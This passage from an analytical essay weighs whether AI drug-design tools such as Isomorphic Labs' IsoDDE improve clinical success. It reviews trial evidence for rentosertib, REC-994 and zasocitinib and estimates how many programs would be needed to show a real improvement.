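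But models can be useful without getting the physics right. According to *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*, researchers looking for new ligands found about as many, of similar quality, with AlphaFold 2's models as with laboratory structures. Tests against known structures had suggested that the models were worse for working out how ligands bind. The best test of IsoDDE is therefore to make the molecules it proposes and see how they perform.

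### Target D

Jaderberg gave one such example in his fifth-anniversary article, which 新智元 describes. Designers gave IsoDDE a specification for an unnamed protein, "Target D", and its design agent searched for two to four days. It first tried many kinds of chemical skeleton, then concentrated on the most promising ones, looking for molecules in which improving any property would make another worse.

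In the laboratory, researchers measured how strongly the molecules affected the target's function at different concentrations, and compared the resulting curves with those of reference molecules from the literature, which had taken human experts three to five years to develop. 新智元 calls the result crushing but gives no numbers.

This is better evidence than a benchmark, because someone made the molecules and they worked. But the two to four days cover only the computer search, while the experts' years presumably included making and testing compounds. IsoDDE may also have learned from the published reference molecules. 新智元 calls the new molecules a perfect starting point for further development, which suggests they were not yet drug candidates. The curves show that a molecule acts on its target, but not whether it is safe or would help a patient.

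### Which failures better molecules could prevent

Bender's 2026 perspective, *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, distinguishes discovering a ligand from discovering a drug. A ligand needs only some of the properties of a drug, which also has to reach the right tissue, stay there long enough, do little harm and treat the disease. All the tests in the February report concern binding, so by this standard they are tests of ligand discovery.

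Better binding could still prevent some clinical failures, partly by allowing lower doses. If predicting affinity takes little compute, chemists can also check each design against hundreds of other human proteins and discard designs likely to cause side effects. This could plausibly reduce toxicity, but the published affinity scores mostly reflect how well IsoDDE ranks different ligands for the same protein. Predicting selectivity requires comparing the same ligand across different proteins, which is a different task.

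The rest of ADMET is harder to predict, partly because the data can mislead. The perspective's supplement describes a data set of bitter and non-bitter compounds in which pieces of sugar rings best identified the bitter ones. Natural products are often bitter and often carry sugars, so the pattern didn't explain the taste. A toxicity model could make a similar mistake, which would probably be harder to spot.

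In the Phase 2 figures from 2008 to 2010, about 18% of projects succeeded, and safety explained 19% of the failures, or nearly 16 projects in every 100. If better design had prevented all of those safety failures, and the rescued drugs had then succeeded as often as the others, the success rate would have risen to roughly 21%. That gain is worth having, but most of the rescued drugs would still have failed for other reasons, usually lack of efficacy.

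The defenders have a better argument about targets that are hard to drug. Companies sometimes pass over a protein with strong genetic support because it has no obvious pocket. If IsoDDE could find hidden pockets and design ligands for them, companies could work on more of these well-supported targets. Better chemistry would then raise the success rate in patients without any new knowledge of the disease. Isomorphic Labs is right to emphasize this possibility, although IsoDDE's low score on hidden pockets suggests that the method still needs much improvement.

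None of this rescues a drug whose target doesn't drive the disease.

### The move into disease biology

Isomorphic now plans to work on that problem too. In its November 2026 funding release, the company said it would expand "deeper into new biology" and bring in partners to study disease mechanisms. Hassabis spoke of "building foundational biology models, deepening our systemic disease understanding".

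Spending money on understanding disease partly concedes the skeptics' point that better molecules aren't enough. But Jaderberg had already told Sequoia Capital that he expected AI to help reveal "the root causes of disease", so this isn't a retreat under criticism. Lowe and Isomorphic seem to agree that the biology matters, but they disagree about whether AI can do much about it soon.

Isomorphic hasn't yet published a test of a disease model comparable to its tests of binding. The scarcity of disease data, which Lowe points out, is one reason to expect slower progress on disease models than on binding. For binding, AI models can learn from about 100,000 known structures of proteins with their ligands, according to Jacobs, and STORM had well over a million affinity measurements.

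Jaderberg explained in the same interview that reinforcement learning, the technique behind much of his earlier work, requires a way to tell whether an attempt was good, though not the right answer in advance. Laboratory tests can often show within days whether a molecule binds. Finding out whether blocking a protein helps patients usually takes a Phase 2 trial, which lasts two or three years and may still not give a clear answer, as with many of Pfizer's failures. Human genetics and better laboratory models could provide earlier clues. Isomorphic would start to answer Lowe's objection if its disease models could use such clues to predict which targets will fail in Phase 2.

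## What clinical trials of AI-designed drugs show so far

Isomorphic has no results from human trials, so the closest evidence comes from other companies' drugs. This evidence is an imperfect guide because those companies used different software, often for different tasks.

### The first count

In 2024 Jayatunga and colleagues at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) searched the pipelines of more than 100 biotech companies built around AI and found 75 drugs that had entered human trials since 2015. They defined "AI-discovered" broadly. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* summarizes their definition as including small molecules, biological drugs and vaccines that AI had discovered, existing drugs for which AI had found a new use, and drugs against targets that AI had picked.

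Of the 24 drugs with Phase 1 results, 21 (about 87%) had succeeded. This rate is usually quoted as 80–90%, compared with a historical average of 40–65%. Only ten drugs had Phase 2 results, and four of those had succeeded.

Luck probably doesn't explain the Phase 1 figure. With 21 successes in 24, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 68% to 97%, entirely above the historical range. But these drugs weren't a random sample, and the repurposed ones had presumably already passed safety tests in people. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports a similar objection from Bender and colleagues, that most AI programs work on established biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely.

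The Phase 2 success rate comes from only ten drugs, so its confidence interval is wide, from 12% to 74%. If the true rate were 30%, ten drugs would still produce four or more successes about 35% of the time. If it were 60%, they would produce four or fewer about 17% of the time. The result is therefore consistent with AI having no effect on efficacy and with AI doubling the success rate.

Analysts disagree about which average to compare the roughly 40% Phase 2 success rate of AI-designed drugs with. BCG's historical average was also about 40%, but the data firm PitchBook used an industry average of 29%, according to BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*. AI-designed drugs look clearly better against PitchBook's figure but not against BCG's.

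### The count in 2026

More drugs have entered trials since then, but few have finished Phase 2. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026), a survey by an AI consultancy, cites an analysis presented to the American Society of Clinical Oncology that year. The analysis counted 117 AI-enabled drugs from 63 companies, of which 60 had completed Phase 1 and eight had completed Phase 2. The Phase 2 count is lower than Jayatunga's ten, presumably because the two teams defined AI drugs or completion differently. Both of the new counts cover completed trials whether or not they succeeded, so they don't update the 40% success rate.

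Several known failures fit the skeptics' expectations. BenevolentAI's BEN-2293, an eczema treatment, proved safe in a trial of 91 adults but did not meet its goals for itch or inflammation. A drug for the nerve disease ALS that Verge Genomics found using AI missed its main efficacy goal in an early trial. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) lists it among the field's high-profile setbacks.

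Individual drugs are more informative than the totals, because it is possible to see what the computer actually did.

| Drug | Did AI choose the target? | Did AI design the molecule? | Did structure matter? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rentosertib | Yes | Yes | Yes | In Phase 3 |
| REC-994 | No | No, it picked an existing compound | No | Stopped in May 2025 |
| Zasocitinib | No | Partly, mostly through physics simulation | Yes | Under US review |

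### Rentosertib

Insilico Medicine, a biotech company listed in Hong Kong, developed rentosertib (formerly ISM001-055) for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that typically kills within two to four years of diagnosis. Its software ranked possible targets using gene activity in patients' tissue, networks of interacting proteins, and the text of papers, grants and trial records. The team limited the search to kinases, a large family of enzymes, and to fairly novel ones that a small molecule could probably block. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) reports that the top-ranked target was TNIK, a kinase nobody had studied as a target for this disease.

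A second program then generated molecules to fit TNIK's pocket. It used crystal structures that other researchers had already published, so the company didn't need AlphaFold to get the structure. The team required each molecule to form a hydrogen bond at one particular point and to fill a cavity at the back. The first molecules bound tightly, but they dissolved poorly, liver enzymes broke them down too fast, and they interfered with enzymes that clear other drugs. The team spent the next stage fixing these faults. Structure therefore helped a good deal with binding and much less with ADMET, as the skeptics would expect. Going from target to candidate took about 18 months.

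The Phase 2a trial enrolled 71 patients in China and gave them a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks. It mainly tested safety, but the researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. Existing drugs only slow the decline in this measure, but it rose by an average of 98.4 mL in patients on the highest once-daily dose, compared with an average fall of 20.3 mL in those on placebo.

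But only 18 patients took that dose, and 12 of them finished the course (Buntz, 2025, *Insilico's AI-designed rentosertib shows promise in first phase 2a trial results*). In the placebo group, 88% finished. Seven patients in the trial stopped because of liver injury or dysfunction, and four of them were also taking nintedanib, an approved drug for the disease. When a third of such a small group drops out, the average can be badly misleading, especially if the patients doing worst were the ones who left.

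Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on September 9, 2026 that it had dosed the first patient in its Phase 3 trial of rentosertib. *Insilico's AI Drug Rentosertib Enters Phase III IPF Trial* (McTiernan, 2026) reports that the trial will enroll 320 patients at 47 centers in China and treat them for 52 weeks. The main measure is the yearly decline in forced vital capacity, which is the standard measure for approval. Results can't arrive before late 2027 and will probably take longer. A clear success would be the best evidence yet, though from only one target, that software can find a good target nobody else was pursuing. Lowe considers that the hardest part of the problem.

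### REC-994

Recursion uses software to compare microscope images of healthy and diseased cells, and looks for compounds that make the diseased cells look healthy again. This approach doesn't require choosing a target protein or knowing its structure. Recursion used it to identify REC-994, an existing compound that neutralizes reactive oxygen molecules, as a possible treatment for cerebral cavernous malformation, in which clusters of leaky blood vessels form in the brain.

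The Phase 2 trial of Recursion's drug enrolled 62 patients and met its safety goal. IntuitionLabs reports that lesions shrank in 50% of patients on the high dose and 28% on placebo. With about 20 patients in each group, the difference is four or five people, which could easily be chance. Longer follow-up didn't confirm the trend, and Recursion discontinued the drug in May 2025.

REC-994 is weak evidence about Isomorphic, because it was developed without structure prediction or molecular design. It fits Scannell's argument about predictive validity better, since making cells look healthy in a dish may have been a poor guide to what would help patients. It is also a reason to be cautious about rentosertib's results in 18 patients.

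### Zasocitinib

Of the three drugs, zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, was designed in the way closest to what Isomorphic's binding models are for. The biotech company Nimbus Therapeutics designed it with Schrödinger, a chemistry software company. The drug targets an immune enzyme called TYK2, and the companies used laboratory structures of the enzyme and free-energy calculations, the same kind of physics simulation that Isomorphic compared IsoDDE with. Because the design work relied mostly on physics rather than machine learning, it is debatable whether zasocitinib counts as an AI drug.

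AI didn't choose TYK2 as the target. Human genetics had already linked the enzyme to psoriasis, and Bristol Myers Squibb has sold another TYK2 drug, deucravacitinib (Sotyktu), since 2022. Takeda, which now owns zasocitinib, compared the two drugs in a Phase 3 trial. After 16 weeks, 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, compared with 13.9% on deucravacitinib. In *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data*, the trial's principal investigator, Stein Gold (2026), attributes the difference to zasocitinib's greater selectivity for TYK2 and its longer-lasting block on an immune signal involved in the disease.

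Since both drugs act on the same target, the difference must come from the molecules or their doses. This is the best evidence for the defenders, because it shows that a better molecule can greatly improve efficacy when the target is right. If IsoDDE really predicts affinity as well as these simulations and at lower cost, Isomorphic could plausibly achieve similar gains for other well-understood targets.

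The same methods don't guarantee a safe drug. Schrödinger stopped developing its own cancer drug, SGR-2921, in August 2025 after two treatment-related deaths in a Phase 1 trial.

### Approvals, and two readings of the record

No drug that AI designed from scratch appears to have won approval by early December 2026. IntuitionLabs found none with full US approval by the end of July, though the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) doesn't record whether a company used AI. Zasocitinib may be the first approved, if it counts as designed from scratch by AI. Pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) reports that the FDA should decide on it in mid-March 2027 and that Takeda has results from nearly 3,000 patients.

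The answer is different under Jayatunga's looser definition, which includes repurposed drugs. In 2020, BenevolentAI used its software to identify baricitinib, an existing arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for Covid-19, and the FDA approved that use in 2022. But baricitinib isn't evidence that AI can design a molecule, because the drug already existed.

Defenders emphasize speed and the quality of the molecules. Insilico Medicine says it takes 12 to 18 months on average to reach a candidate, instead of the usual 2.5 to 4 years, and makes only 60 to 200 molecules per program. Even if the company's figures are only roughly right, that would be a real saving. A higher Phase 1 success rate could also yield more drugs from the same number of candidates, about 75% more if 87% passed instead of 50% and later success rates didn't change.

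Most of those candidates would still fail. If the later phases succeeded at the 2008–2009 rates that PharmaTimes reported, the overall chance of success would rise from 4.5% to about 8%. ProMarket reports that BCG itself judged the net effect positive but modest.

Skeptics reply that AI has sped up the easier part of drug development. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery*, a review, suggests that the main benefit may be faster preclinical work, because AI-designed drugs seem to progress through trials at about the same rate as others. Rentosertib shows the limits of that benefit, since it took five and a half years to reach Phase 3 after Insilico named it as a candidate in early 2021.

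*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* goes further and argues from the two success rates that AI does well at designing the molecule, which Phase 1 tests, but adds nothing yet to the biological idea, which Phase 2 tests. This is probably right as a general tendency, but ten drugs are too few to establish it, and zasocitinib shows that the division isn't so neat. The present evidence doesn't establish whether AI improves efficacy or leaves it unchanged.

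### What Isomorphic's first trials could show

Isomorphic is five years old, so it is not unusually late in reaching its first Phase 1 trial. The 2026 oncology analysis found that companies took a median of 6.5 years from founding to reach that stage.

A successful Phase 1 trial would show that people can tolerate the drug and that enough of it gets into the blood. Other companies' AI drugs already pass Phase 1 fairly reliably, so another success wouldn't resolve the doubt about efficacy. Phase 1 cancer trials are a partial exception because they usually enroll people with the disease and can detect whether tumors shrink. Iambic Therapeutics' AI-designed drug against HER2 shrank tumors in 28% of the patients whose disease could be measured. But HER2 has been a proven cancer target for decades, so the trial mostly tested the molecule. The same would be true of a trial of an Isomorphic drug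 for a familiar target.

To show that its drugs succeed more often than usual, Isomorphic would need many programs. Suppose that the historical Phase 2 success rate is *p*₀ = 30% and Isomorphic's true rate is *p*₁ = 50%, which would be an enormous improvement. The approximate number of programs needed to tell them apart is

*n* = [1.96√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)².

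The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided 5% false-alarm rate, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. The numerator is about 1.74 and the denominator is 0.04, so Isomorphic would need about 44 programs with Phase 2 results, more than five times as many as the 2026 analysis found in the entire field. If the true rate were 40%, it would need about 172.

Even results from 44 programs might be misleading. The formula assumes that programs succeed or fail independently, but several drugs for the same target would not. A company that chose only well-established targets should also beat 30% with ordinary chemistry, so a fair comparison would be with other companies' drugs for similar targets.

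A direct comparison like Takeda's needs only one program. If a drug from Isomorphic clearly beat an existing drug for the same target, that would be good evidence of better design, but little evidence about how well the company chooses targets. Isomorphic could also publish how long every program, including the abandoned ones, took to reach a candidate and how many molecules chemists had to make. Those figures would test the claim that its methods speed up discovery, years before any Phase 2 result.

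*A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* ranks evidence by how demanding the test is, with benchmarks on the second tier and new laboratory experiments on the third. The February 2026 tests of IsoDDE are mostly second-tier evidence. Target D is third-tier, though it has no published numbers.

Testing whether a model can choose targets is harder, but it doesn't have to wait for Isomorphic's own trials. Ren and colleagues trained Insilico's target-finding models on data from before a certain date and checked whether they predicted the targets that drug companies later took up. But companies often take up targets that turn out to be wrong, so a model can do well on that test by predicting which targets will be popular. Isomorphic could instead publish dated forecasts of which drugs in other companies' Phase 2 trials will work. The industry runs enough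 of these trials to provide a useful sample within a few years.
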